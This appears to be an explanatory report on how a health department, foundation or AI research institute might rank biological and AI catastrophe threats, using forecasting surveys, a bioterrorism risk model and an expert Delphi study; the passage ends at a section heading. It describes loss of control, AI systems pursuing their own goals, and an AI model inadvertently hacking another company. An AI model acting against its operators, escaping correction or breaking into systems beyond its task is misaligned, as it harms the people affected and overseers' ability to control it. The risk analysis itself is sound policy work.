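# Deciding which AI and biological threats an institution should act on first

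## What it means to rank threats for one institution

Threat prioritisation means deciding which possible disasters to act on first when there isn't enough money, staff or attention to address them all. A threat here is a kind of event that could cause mass harm, such as a pandemic. Governments choose among threats when they plan for emergencies, foundations when they decide what to fund, and research groups when they pick their next project. Many do this without much method. According to *Worst Things First?*, a book on environmental regulation, government agencies typically have no explicit way of setting priorities. Much of the theory of prioritisation developed in that field.

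Three fictional institutions illustrate the problem. A national health department runs vaccination programmes, disease surveillance and emergency planning for public hospitals. A private foundation gives grants in any country and on any subject its trustees approve. An AI research institute employs a few dozen scientists who test AI systems and study how to keep them under control.

Each of the three could save itself work by copying an existing ranking, such as the one 272 experts made of AI risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). There is little evidence that different institutions view risks differently. In the survey behind the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), governments, companies and other groups broadly agreed on the most severe risks of the next two years, though governments and companies worried more than others about an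 economic downturn.

The better objection is that institutions can do different things. Suppose all three agree that loss of control of an AI system is the worst threat. The health department has no authority over AI companies and no staff who could test a model. If it put that threat first and spent accordingly, it would probably improve safety very little, and no one else would buy the country's vaccines.

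### The threats

An institution has six threats to rank. A natural pandemic begins when an infectious disease passes from animals to people, or changes so that it spreads more easily, and then travels around the world. In a laboratory accident, a dangerous organism that scientists are studying escapes, for instance through an infected worker. A deliberate epidemic starts when someone releases a disease on purpose. This counts as two threats because some attackers would need help from an AI system and others would not. Restrictions on AI models do not stop attackers who don't need that help.

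The remaining two threats come more directly from AI. In an AI-enabled cyberattack, people use AI to break into or sabotage computer systems, for example by having it search for software flaws. Loss of control is an event in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries, uses a similar definition, in which nobody controls the system and there is no clear path to regaining control.

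AI is changing fast enough to put any ranking of threats out of date. As of December 2026, AI systems work as agents, meaning that they plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. In September OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and it limited the strongest capabilities to trusted testers at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). In November the FBI warned that hackers were using AI to automate attacks on banks, healthcare and government, and some intruders gained privileged access in under three hours (International Business Times UK, *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*, 2026). In February Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities that loss of control would require, but their evidence stopped before December 2025. In July OpenAI's models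 inadvertently hacked another AI company, Hugging Face (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

### Six terms for comparing them

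The numbers in these examples are for illustration only.

- *Probability* is the chance that an event of a stated size happens within a stated period. Example: a 2% chance each year of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people comes to about 18% over ten years.
- *Severity* is the harm the event would do if it happened, in deaths or money. Example: 500,000 deaths.
- *Expected loss* is the probability multiplied by the harm, usually per year. Example: 2% a year times 500,000 deaths is 10,000 deaths a year.
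- *Urgency* is how much of an action's benefit disappears if the action starts later. Example: better hospital ventilation that lasts thirty years loses about a fifteenth of its benefit if it arrives two years late, while a test meant to decide whether a model is safe to release loses nearly all of it once the model is out.
- *Tractability* is how much of a problem a given increase in money or effort would solve. Example: doubling the number of laboratory inspectors prevents one accident in ten.
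- *Neglectedness* is how little others already spend on a problem, and so how much an extra unit adds in proportion. Example: $1 million adds 10% to a field that gets $10 million a year, and 0.1% to one that gets $1 billion.

A probability is close to useless without the size of the harm and the period it covers. Studies of catastrophes therefore set a catastrophe threshold, the level of harm above which an event counts, and two studies with different thresholds can report very different probabilities without contradicting each other. Expected loss also leaves out information needed for planning. A 0.1% yearly chance of ten million deaths comes to 10,000 expected deaths a year, the same as the epidemic in the list, but a health department would have to prepare quite differently for the two.

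Urgency is the term people use most loosely. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) bases it on harm already occurring, how fast that harm spreads, and the time left to intervene. The time left is closest to what a planner needs. Harm already occurring is a weaker guide, because acting on a steady harm may work just as well next year, while a threat that has never materialised may require a decision this month.

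Tractability and neglectedness can favour different problems. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses ageing as an example. Ageing causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health, but very few institutes work on its physical causes, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard. Mass immunisation of children works extremely well, but governments and large foundations already pay for it. Neglect is therefore an encouraging sign only when others have stayed away for bad reasons.

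### Five questions to settle first

Before anyone estimates anything, the institution needs to know its duties, its powers, the money and staff it can commit, the period over which others will judge it, and whose losses it counts. The three example institutions would answer roughly like this.

| | Health department | Foundation | AI research institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Protect the health of the country's residents | Whatever its founding documents and trustees allow | Produce research on the safety of AI systems |
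| Powers | Orders to public hospitals, vaccine purchases, disease surveillance | Grants and advocacy, with no authority over anyone | Tests, methods and publications; access to models where developers agree |
| Money and staff | Large budget, mostly committed in advance | Smaller budget, free to move; few specialists | Little money, scarce technical skill |
| Period | One budget year to one term of government | Ten years or more | One to three years per project |
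| Whose losses | The country's residents | Everyone alive, and future people if the trustees so choose | Everyone alive |

The foundation has the widest choice. It can come close to what the EA Forum's *Cause Prioritization* page calls cause neutrality: comparing areas as far apart as animal welfare and human extinction, and spending money wherever it does the most good. A legislature has already made most of that choice for the health department. The first American attempts to rank environmental risks were limited in the same way. Hammitt's *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis* describes how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared only risks over which it had at least some legal authority. It is reasonable for a department to have a narrow duty, but this can leave gaps in what the government as a whole covers. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research centre in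 Cambridge, argues that national governments have a duty to their citizens to manage global catastrophic risks, including pandemics and harmful uses of AI. If the health department rightly ranks loss of control low, another part of the government has to treat it as a high priority.

An institution's powers determine which part of a threat it can work on. A health department cannot stop hackers, but cyberattacks are still partly its concern, because it can require backups and drills so that wards keep running when the computers fail. More than 65 cyberattacks disrupted patient care between January 2022 and September 2026, according to an American study reported in The National's *How are hospitals preparing for increased cyber attacks and power cuts?* (2026). Hospitals diverted ambulances and cancelled operations. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considers it highly likely that AI-powered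 malware will feature in a ransomware attack on the country's critical infrastructure by 2028, according to Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028*. (Ransomware locks up an organisation's files until it pays.) Because institutions have different powers, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, addresses governments, industry and philanthropies separately in *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, on the misuse of AI in biology.

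The kind of money and staff an institution has matters as well as the amount. 80,000 Hours advises individuals to favour problems that suit them, arguing that the top performers in a field often achieve 10 to 100 times as much as the median. That range is probably too high for institutions, because they can hire. But hiring takes time, and an institute full of machine-learning researchers would be slow to become good at vaccine logistics. It would also have to choose among problems within its own subject. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has headings for system evaluations, loss-of-control assessment and secure facilities for testing, among others.

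The order of threats can change with the period considered. Respondents to the World Economic Forum survey ranked "adverse outcomes of AI" 30th among the risks of the next two years and 5th among those of the next ten. A minister responsible for the next budget and a trustee responsible for the next decade could therefore use the same survey and rank threats differently. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk attributes part of this to political systems giving leaders little reason to think about slow or distant problems. An institution can correct for this by considering when harm may occur separately from when others will judge its work. For example, a department with a one-year budget can still buy something this year that becomes useful in eight years.

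Whose losses to count is a question of values, and the choice can greatly change how threats compare. Suppose a pandemic would kill five million people worldwide, including 50,000 in the health department's country, and a cyberattack on that country's hospitals would kill 500. The pandemic is 100 times worse if the department counts only residents and 10,000 times worse if it counts everyone.

Counting future people widens the gap further for any threat that could end civilisation. Longtermists hold that effects on the far future should weigh very heavily in decisions today, and 80,000 Hours measure the size of problems in that way. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government cannot give the far future that much weight. They say a prominent longtermist argument implies reducing the risk of existential catastrophe even at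 extreme cost to the present generation, which is more than a democracy can ask of its voters. They also think a government does not need the argument, since ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending more on preventing catastrophes than governments do. Their online summary, *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, still gives future people a supplementary role, because it recommends that governments fund measures aimed at the long term where present citizens are willing to pay for them. A private foundation does not answer to voters, so it can give future people more weight than this.

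### Threats, scenarios or actions

An institution can rank threats, such as laboratory accidents. It can also rank scenarios, which are specific ways a threat could happen, such as a ransomware attack that closes a region's hospitals for a month in winter. Or it can rank actions, such as paying for offline backups of patient records.

Ranking threats is a natural and useful place to start. The EPA's *Reducing Risk* argues for it on the grounds that risk gives people a common language for problems that otherwise have little in common. Hammitt recounts that the EPA learned from its first ranking that its resources had followed the public's view of the largest risks, which differed from its staff's.

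Hammitt calls a ranking of risks "neither necessary nor sufficient" for deciding where resources should go. In his hypothetical example, risk A is the largest, followed by B and then C, but the next sum of money would reduce C the most, then A, then B. Suppose the expected losses are 10,000, 6,000 and 2,000 deaths a year, and an extra $10 million would remove 1% of A, 0.5% of B or 20% of C. The money would save 100 lives a year if spent on A, 30 on B and 400 on C. Each percentage is a "share removed", the fraction of a threat's expected loss that a given action by a given institution would take away. It depends on the institution as much as on the threat, so a world ranking of threats cannot provide it.

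The ranking also depends on how threats are grouped, and no grouping is the correct one. If deliberate epidemics carry an expected loss of 3,000 deaths a year and laboratory accidents 2,000, deliberate epidemics rank first. If deliberate epidemics are then split into those with AI help and those without, at 1,500 deaths each, laboratory accidents rank first, even though the risks are the same. 80,000 Hours similarly warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem, such as malaria, tends to look more pressing than a broad one, such as global health, so anyone with a favourite cause can improve its ranking by redefining it.

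Most rankings of threats also leave out what current programmes achieve, because they cover the risk that remains under existing controls. Unsafe drinking water ranks low in rich countries because those countries treat their water, so the low rank is not a reason to stop treating it.

Scenarios help with some of this, because experts can put a probability on a specific chain of events more easily than on "cyberattacks", and a planner can see at which point each institution could step in. But adding detail to a scenario makes it more convincing even though it becomes less probable. A short set of scenarios also can't cover everything that could go wrong, so a department that prepares only for those may be unable to respond to one that was left out.

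An institution spends its money on actions. Ranking them gives credit to measures that work against several threats at once, such as better disease surveillance, which helps whether an outbreak began in nature, in a laboratory or with an attacker. It also makes side effects easier to see. For example, research meant to prepare for pandemics can add to the number of laboratories where an accident could happen. But ranking actions takes more information than ranking threats, because someone must also estimate how well each action works, what it costs and what else it changes. Hammitt accepts a ranking of threats as a short cut where the largest threats are also the cheapest to reduce. That might hold for similar pollutants, but it seems much less likely for threats ranging from pandemics to loss of control of AI, and least likely for an institution with power over only one or two of them.

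The way to rank also depends on the purpose. When the aim is to get the most risk reduction from a budget, Hammitt favours having experts rank actions. When the aim is political agreement, citizens and their representatives have to take part, and a list of either threats or actions may work. People can support the same action for different reasons. For example, a minister worried about natural outbreaks and one worried about attackers might both vote for the same surveillance system.

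An institution with a budget to spend ranks actions, using its estimates of the threats. It first estimates the probability and harm of each biological and AI threat on one scale. Then it lists the actions within its powers and estimates what each would cost, what share of a threat it would remove, and whether it would lose most of its value if delayed. It uses these estimates to put the actions in order.

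It also has to ask which missing evidence could change that order, and whether that evidence is worth waiting for. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma." With AI, the estimates can also change while an institution is still deciding. Less than three months before Lifland and colleagues made their November forecast, the most bullish of them had given only even odds that AI able to replace the best human researchers would arrive before 2029.

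## Estimating biological threats

Four of the six threats are biological: natural pandemics, laboratory accidents, and deliberate epidemics with and without help from AI. Past outbreaks are a good guide to natural pandemics and a rough one to laboratory accidents. They are a poor guide to deliberate epidemics, because no terrorist has caused one and attackers choose what they do. Estimates of that threat have to come from models and expert surveys, and are much less certain.

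### What past outbreaks can show

Diseases jump from animals to people by chance, at a rate that changes slowly, so counting past pandemics gives a usable estimate of how often future ones will occur. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates that each year there is a 5% chance of a pandemic that kills about 100,000 people and a 1% chance of one the size of COVID-19.

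Even for natural pandemics, people disagree about which centuries to count and how much modern medicine has changed the odds. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, ran a tournament in which teams estimated the chance of a disease killing more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the teams most often estimated a historical rate of 0.3 to 0.35% a year, which implies a 20 to 24% chance by 2100. Their final forecasts for natural diseases were far lower, with a median of 3.63% among superforecasters (people with a measured record of accurate forecasts) and 8.14% among experts on biological risk. Forecasters cited vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance as reasons. The superforecasters' median is about a sixth of the historical figure, which is a steep discount given that more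 travel and older populations raise the risk.

Attackers can see a defence and go around it. Their interests also come in waves. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen a year in the 2010s. Public records miss plots that failed early or that police stopped quietly. For one well-known poison, they show about eight incidents in the United States this century, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

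The absence of past attacks is also weak evidence that the risk is low. The chance of fifty years without a terrorist epidemic is 95% if the true probability is 0.1% a year, and still 61% if it is 1% a year. An institution can't tell from that record alone which probability is right, even though one is ten times the other.

Laboratory accidents fall in between. They are unplanned, so better records would improve the estimates, but forecasters in the tournament disagreed about whether to count only confirmed escapes or also suspected ones and near misses. The median superforecaster expected 0.68 escapes that kill at least 1,000 people by 2050, and the median expert expected 0.5. Both forecasts imply roughly a 2% chance of such an escape each year.

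### Attackers who adapt

In its 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ranked biological agents by the risk that terrorists would use them, so that the government could decide which to defend against first. The White House had set the assessment's scope. DHS used an event tree, a diagram that splits an attack into stages, with a probability on each branch. Intelligence analysts supplied the probabilities for the terrorists' own decisions, such as which agent to choose.

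The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) harshly criticized the department's assessment. It lists mathematical and statistical mistakes that corrupted the results, needlessly complicated probability models, and far more detail than the data could support. The reviewing committee's deepest objection, as worded in a draft that the department later quoted, was that the probability of an attacker's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". The committee wanted models in which terrorists observe American defences and then choose whatever best serves their aims. It said that nobody should base decisions on the assessment until the department fixed the faults.

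Whether an attacker adapts to defenses can change which defense a government should choose. In an invented example, an attack would kill 1,000 people in city A or 600 in city B, and analysts give a 70% chance that the attacker picks A, so the average attack kills 880. The government can either guard A, which cuts deaths there to 200, or stock a treatment that cuts deaths in both cities by 45%. If the 70% chance stays fixed, guarding A saves 560 lives per attack and the treatment saves 396. But an attacker who wants the most deaths would choose A if it were unguarded and B if A were guarded. Against that attacker, guarding A saves only 400 lives, while the treatment saves 450.

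DHS (2008) accepted many of the recommendations but rejected the verdict. It said the committee had found only one real error, which had no effect on the results. Its analysts had already considered terrorists' aims when assigning probabilities, and a simpler analysis run alongside the event tree had confirmed 75 to 80% of the ranking. A year earlier, the committee's interim report had called the method "adequate but incomplete".

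The department's best argument was that the alternative, a model in which attackers always choose the most harmful option, becomes worst-case planning because it assumes they have knowledge they lack. Even the US government, with years of work on such models, could not always predict what an attack would do. A realistic model would have to be based on what terrorists *believe* an attack would achieve, and there was almost no data on that.

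A fixed probability of attack is acceptable for a first estimate of how large the threat is today, but it is a bad basis for choosing a defence, because the defence may change that probability. An institution without a model of attackers can still ask how a determined attacker would respond to each action it considers.

### From AI tests to expected deaths

AI companies test whether their systems can help with biological work, but these tests don't measure the probability of an epidemic. Righetti, a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, built a model to estimate that probability from test scores. It covers epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people within three years and are caused by "lone wolves", meaning up to five people who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. Larger groups and states would add to the total risk.

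The model multiplies six quantities:

1. the number of people with a given level of training and enough money;
2. the share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory;
3. the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles, including the police;
4. the share of capable people who would try in a given year;
5. the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, which Righetti puts at 20%;
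6. the number of deaths if it does.

In the main AI scenario, a controlled trial has found that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus within three months by 10 percentage points, and judges have rated AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. Righetti assumes that no new safeguards follow, that AI also helps people with doctorates, and that more people try once they think they can succeed. The table gives Righetti's central inputs. Where an input differs in the AI scenario, the AI value follows an arrow. The last row is the product of the inputs.

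| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would overcome practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try, per million capable people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance of an attack per year | 0.59% → 1.2% | 0.16% → 3.4% | 0.05% → 1.0% |

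Across the three groups, the chance of an attack is about 0.8% a year at the baseline and 5.6% in the AI scenario. One attack in five becomes an epidemic, so the annual chance of an epidemic is about 0.16% at the baseline and 1.1% in the AI scenario. Righetti's published figures, 0.15% and 1.0%, come from a simulation that repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn from their ranges.

In the table, biologists with doctorates are the smallest group but account for about three quarters of the baseline threat. In the AI scenario, science graduates account for about 60%. Checks on laboratory staff would therefore address much of the present threat, but a much smaller share of the threat AI might create.

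Education statistics support the estimate of how many people have the relevant training, and natural epidemics give a fair idea of how many people would die, but the number who would try is closer to guesswork. Righetti looked at past attempts to obtain biological weapons and judged that about two science graduates in thirty years might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could, or 0.01 per million people a year. A comparison with plots to kill American presidents gave a rate ten times as high. The model uses 0.03 for science graduates.

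The effects of skill and willingness also multiply. If AI raised only the graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10%, the model's estimate would still be below 10,000 expected deaths a year. If their willingness also rose to one per million, the estimate would exceed 100,000.

Righetti's main result is an increase in expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. At the $8.75 million that American officials use as the value of a life, the extra 12,000 deaths amount to a loss of about $100 billion a year. Dividing 12,000 deaths by the 0.85-percentage-point rise in the probability of an epidemic gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, but the model uses 2.5 million as its input.

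The gap probably arises because 2.5 million is a mean, which a few enormous epidemics pull upwards, while 2,000 and 14,000 are medians of the simulated results. Ranking threats by expected loss requires means. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, as skewed quantities often do, their mean is about four times their median, so the baseline would be closer to 8,000 deaths a year than 2,000.

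Righetti's 90% ranges are wide, at 0.02 to 1.4% a year for the baseline and 0.15 to 13% for the AI scenario. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%. They had read Righetti's reasoning first, so their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be, and some of their individual ranges did not overlap. In a more severe scenario, in which AI also helps people find new dangerous viruses, Righetti's estimate rises to 1.3% a year and about 52,000 deaths.

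### What forecasters expect

Some of Righetti's evidence for these inputs came from a larger survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in 2025. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

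The median expert gave 0.3%. The institute then asked how the answer would change if AI systems reached various capabilities. The median rose to 1.5% for a scenario in which AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. It rose by a similar amount for several other capabilities, and the forecasters' answers resembled the experts'.

The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also kept their models closed and protected them against misuse, and the law required companies selling synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the measures together would remove about two thirds of the total risk and almost nine tenths of the part that AI had added. These are opinions about policies that no one had yet tried in full, but they are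 among the few published figures that an institution can use for the share removed.

Medians do not show how widely the participants disagreed. Righetti reports that their estimates of how often people would succeed in the laboratory ranged over several orders of magnitude. Their answers on whether a known design could start an epidemic at all formed two separate clusters, so the median may describe almost nobody's view.

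AI reached the virology threshold almost immediately, although most participants had expected this to happen after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top team in April 2025. AI had probably also met a second condition, which was to give strong answers to long questions about biological threats. Leading models now far outperform expert virologists on the virology test. These results do not show whether AI can enable large numbers of non-experts to make a virus. A laboratory trial with 153 novices found no significant benefit from using mid-2025 models.

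An institution probably should not replace 0.3% with 1.5%. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts a similar question after AI had passed the virology test. Their question covered accidental as well as deliberate releases, and outbreaks that cost $1 trillion as well as those that kill 100,000 people. The median was still 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after seeing the results of the novice trial. Half of the first answers lay between 0.005% and 1%, a 200-fold spread.

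The simplest explanation is that people had expected a high test score to mean more practical help than it did. But when Parry and colleagues asked participants to imagine a later trial in which AI raised novices' success from 5% to 25%, the median rose to 0.7%. A department that adopts 0.2% today should therefore plan to revise it when someone tests newer models.

### An older disagreement

The 2022 tournament shows how widely the estimates of two careful groups can differ. The institute surveyed 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including 14 specialists in biological risk, before and after they debated one another. The table gives median probabilities by 2100 from the final survey. A catastrophe here means the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years.

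| | Superforecasters | Biological risk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from a natural disease | 1% | 0.85% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered disease | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction from a natural disease | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Extinction from an engineered disease | 0.01% | 1% |

The two groups gave nearly the same estimates for natural catastrophes, where they could draw on the historical record, but their estimates of the risk of extinction from an engineered disease differed by a factor of 100.

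The experts' answers are hard to reconcile. They gave engineered diseases the higher chance of catastrophe, yet their median forecast for biological weapons attacks with more than 100,000 deaths by 2050 was zero. Superforecasters expected 0.15 such attacks by states and 0.038 by others, which is about 0.14% a year for the second group. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected their answers, or may have been thinking of other routes to catastrophe, such as an AI system releasing a disease.

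Only seven of the biological risk experts completed the final survey, and the institute had recruited some experts through organisations concerned with human extinction. Superforecasters have a better record, but on questions that resolve within a few years. They also came closest to predicting the results of the novice trial, while virologists did worst. This is a reason to lean towards the superforecasters on near-term questions, but it is very little evidence about forecasts for 2100.

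### The sceptics' case

Sceptics doubt that AI changes much, because information was never the main obstacle. An attack takes many other steps, including making and releasing an organism. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concludes that the AI models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk beyond what the internet already allowed. It also found no detailed model or data connecting better information to a greater chance of an attack.

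The first obstacle is hands-on skill. Laboratory work involves trial and error, and specialists told Righetti that new students can need months to carry out a procedure, even under supervision. Others replied that many of the classic examples of this difficulty date from the 1980s and 1990s, and that the work has since become easier. AI systems also answer questions that virologists had thought outsiders would find obscure. The results of the novice trial support the sceptics, at least for models from 2025.

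The attacker must then produce and release the agent. One of Righetti's reviewers pointed out that government weapons programmes had to work hard to turn organisms into usable weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult, failed several times with biological agents and turned to nerve gas. But many of the specialists Righetti interviewed thought these steps much easier than the laboratory work, and an infectious disease spreads by itself once it has taken hold.

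Motive is the strongest part of the sceptics' case. Most terrorists want attention or political change, and they have simpler weapons. An epidemic would also kill their own supporters. Others reply that a few ideologies do favour mass death, that people acting alone have fewer allies to protect, and that the attacks of September 2001 had no precedent either. These replies show that some people are willing to attack, which few sceptics deny.

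Someone who doubts that many people want to carry out a biological attack can still accept Righetti's model, which assumes that fewer than one capable person in a million tries each year. The dispute is over how much AI multiplies that small risk, and the answer may change quickly. In July 2026, Homeland Security Newswire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* summarised an article by Matt Field in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Field found that plenty of hurdles remained, but quoted an expert who expected a much riskier situation within a year unless someone intervened.

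### Five-year figures and ranges

A minister or trustee usually plans for several years. If an event has probability *p* each year, the chance of at least one in five years is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵, which is close to 5*p* when *p* is small.

| Event | Per year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic with about 100,000 deaths | 5% | 23% |
| Pandemic the size of COVID-19 | 1% | 4.9% |
| Laboratory escape with at least 1,000 deaths | about 2% | about 10% |
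| Human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Lone-attacker epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths, baseline | 0.15% | 0.75% |
| The same, in Righetti's AI scenario | 1.0% | 4.9% |

The rows use different thresholds and some overlap, so nobody should add them up or rank them as they stand.

The formula assumes that the yearly probability stays the same, which is reasonable for natural pandemics but doubtful for threats that depend on AI. If the probability changes, the planner multiplies together the chances of getting through each year safely and subtracts the result from one. For example, if the yearly risk rose from 0.3% to 0.5%, 0.8%, 1.1% and then 1.5%, the five-year risk would be 4.1%. Using the first year's figure throughout would give 1.5%, and using the last year's would give 7.3%.

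Each estimate also needs a range, with a note of what the range measures. Righetti's range of 0.02 to 1.4% reflects one person's uncertainty. The range of 0.005 to 1% from Parry and colleagues covers the middle half of many people's best guesses, so it doesn't include each person's own uncertainty. A useful entry in a department's file might read: "0.2% a year for a human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage; before the novice trial, half of forecasters said between 0.005% and 1%."

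Multiplying the ends of two ranges exaggerates the uncertainty, because it assumes that both values are low or both are high. Multiplying Righetti's baseline range for probability by the range of 100,000 to 10 million deaths per epidemic would give 20 to 140,000 deaths a year, whereas the simulation gives 146 to 35,000.

The high end of the range of possible death tolls deserves the most care. Righetti asked reviewers to imagine an epidemic with a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing 100,000 and a 10% chance of killing 10 million. The expected toll is about 1.05 million, 1 million of which comes from the least likely outcome. A planner who left out that outcome would underestimate the expected toll by a factor of more than 20.

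## Estimating AI threats

Planners can count past pandemics, but they have almost no record of AI catastrophes. As with terrorist epidemics, the lack of one so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Estimates therefore come from expert opinion and tests of how current models behave.

### What 272 experts expect

The ranking in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* came from a Delphi study, in which anonymous participants answer in rounds, see one another's reasons and may change their answers. The research group MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland ran three rounds between September and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. The 272 participants were experts from 37 countries, and 214 finished all three rounds. Almost all had worked on AI risk for at least two years.

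The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination and loss of privacy to weapons. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years, as MIT FutureTech explains next to its online chart of the answers. The researchers described each level in ten areas, including privacy and democratic norms. The table shows two of these areas.

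| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | No injuries, or minor ones | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

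No level covers losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. The researchers had planned to start the top level at $10 billion, but they raised the threshold to $100 billion because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. They left the level below unchanged.

Experts answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and companies add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers deliberately kept the second description short, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

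These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual. The last column gives the chance of catastrophe under pragmatic mitigations.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
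| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 stayed at 5% or more. The estimate for environmental harm is one of the least reliable, because only 34 of the experts said they knew the subject.

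The intervals in the table overlap, so the order of the five is not settled. They reflect how much the average might have changed with a different group of similar experts, but not how wrong all such experts might be.

Average severity is also a poor way to find the worst catastrophes. A step up the scale can mean 10,000 times as many deaths. A risk that is certain to be severe and one that is equally likely to be substantial or catastrophic both average 4, but could have very different expected losses. AI systems pursuing their own goals, the risk closest to loss of control, had about a 17% chance of catastrophe. This risk was not in the top five by average severity, even though its chance of catastrophe was higher than that of false information. An institution concerned with catastrophes should rank risks by their chance of catastrophe.

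### Who should act

The experts also rated seven kinds of actor for how vulnerable they were to each risk and how responsible they were for addressing it. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists three parts of responsibility:

- *Capability* is how far the actor has the skills and resources to address the risk.
- *Obligation* is how far it should take the lead.
- *Causal influence* is how far it causes or contributes to the harm.

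Developers of general-purpose AI and "governance actors", the bodies that make or enforce rules for AI, scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for responsibility on nearly every risk. Members of the public scored 4 or 5 for vulnerability but 2 or 3 for responsibility, and AI users scored similarly. The experts considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors. Health care scored 4 for vulnerability to loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI.

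The researchers think this separation gives developers too little reason to act. A company that slows down to make its model safer bears the cost itself, while most of the benefit goes to others. They suggest regulation, liability and compulsory insurance to make developers pay for more of the harm.

These ratings are more useful for deciding who should have a legal duty than for planning one institution's budget. Each expert gave a single score for responsibility, so a high score could mean that an actor can act or only that it ought to. An institution planning its budget needs to know what it can do. The health department would count as a user of AI in its hospitals, but it does not regulate AI developers. The foundation and the research institute do not fit any of the seven categories well.

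A planner would be mistaken to treat the fall from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks as a "share removed" of 43%, because it is the experts' guess at what every sensible measure by every government and company would achieve together. Higher risks also had more room to fall, and the researchers could not tell whether larger falls reflected this or the experts' belief that those risks are easier to reduce. They did not ask the experts which measures would work.

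### Why the percentages cannot be added up

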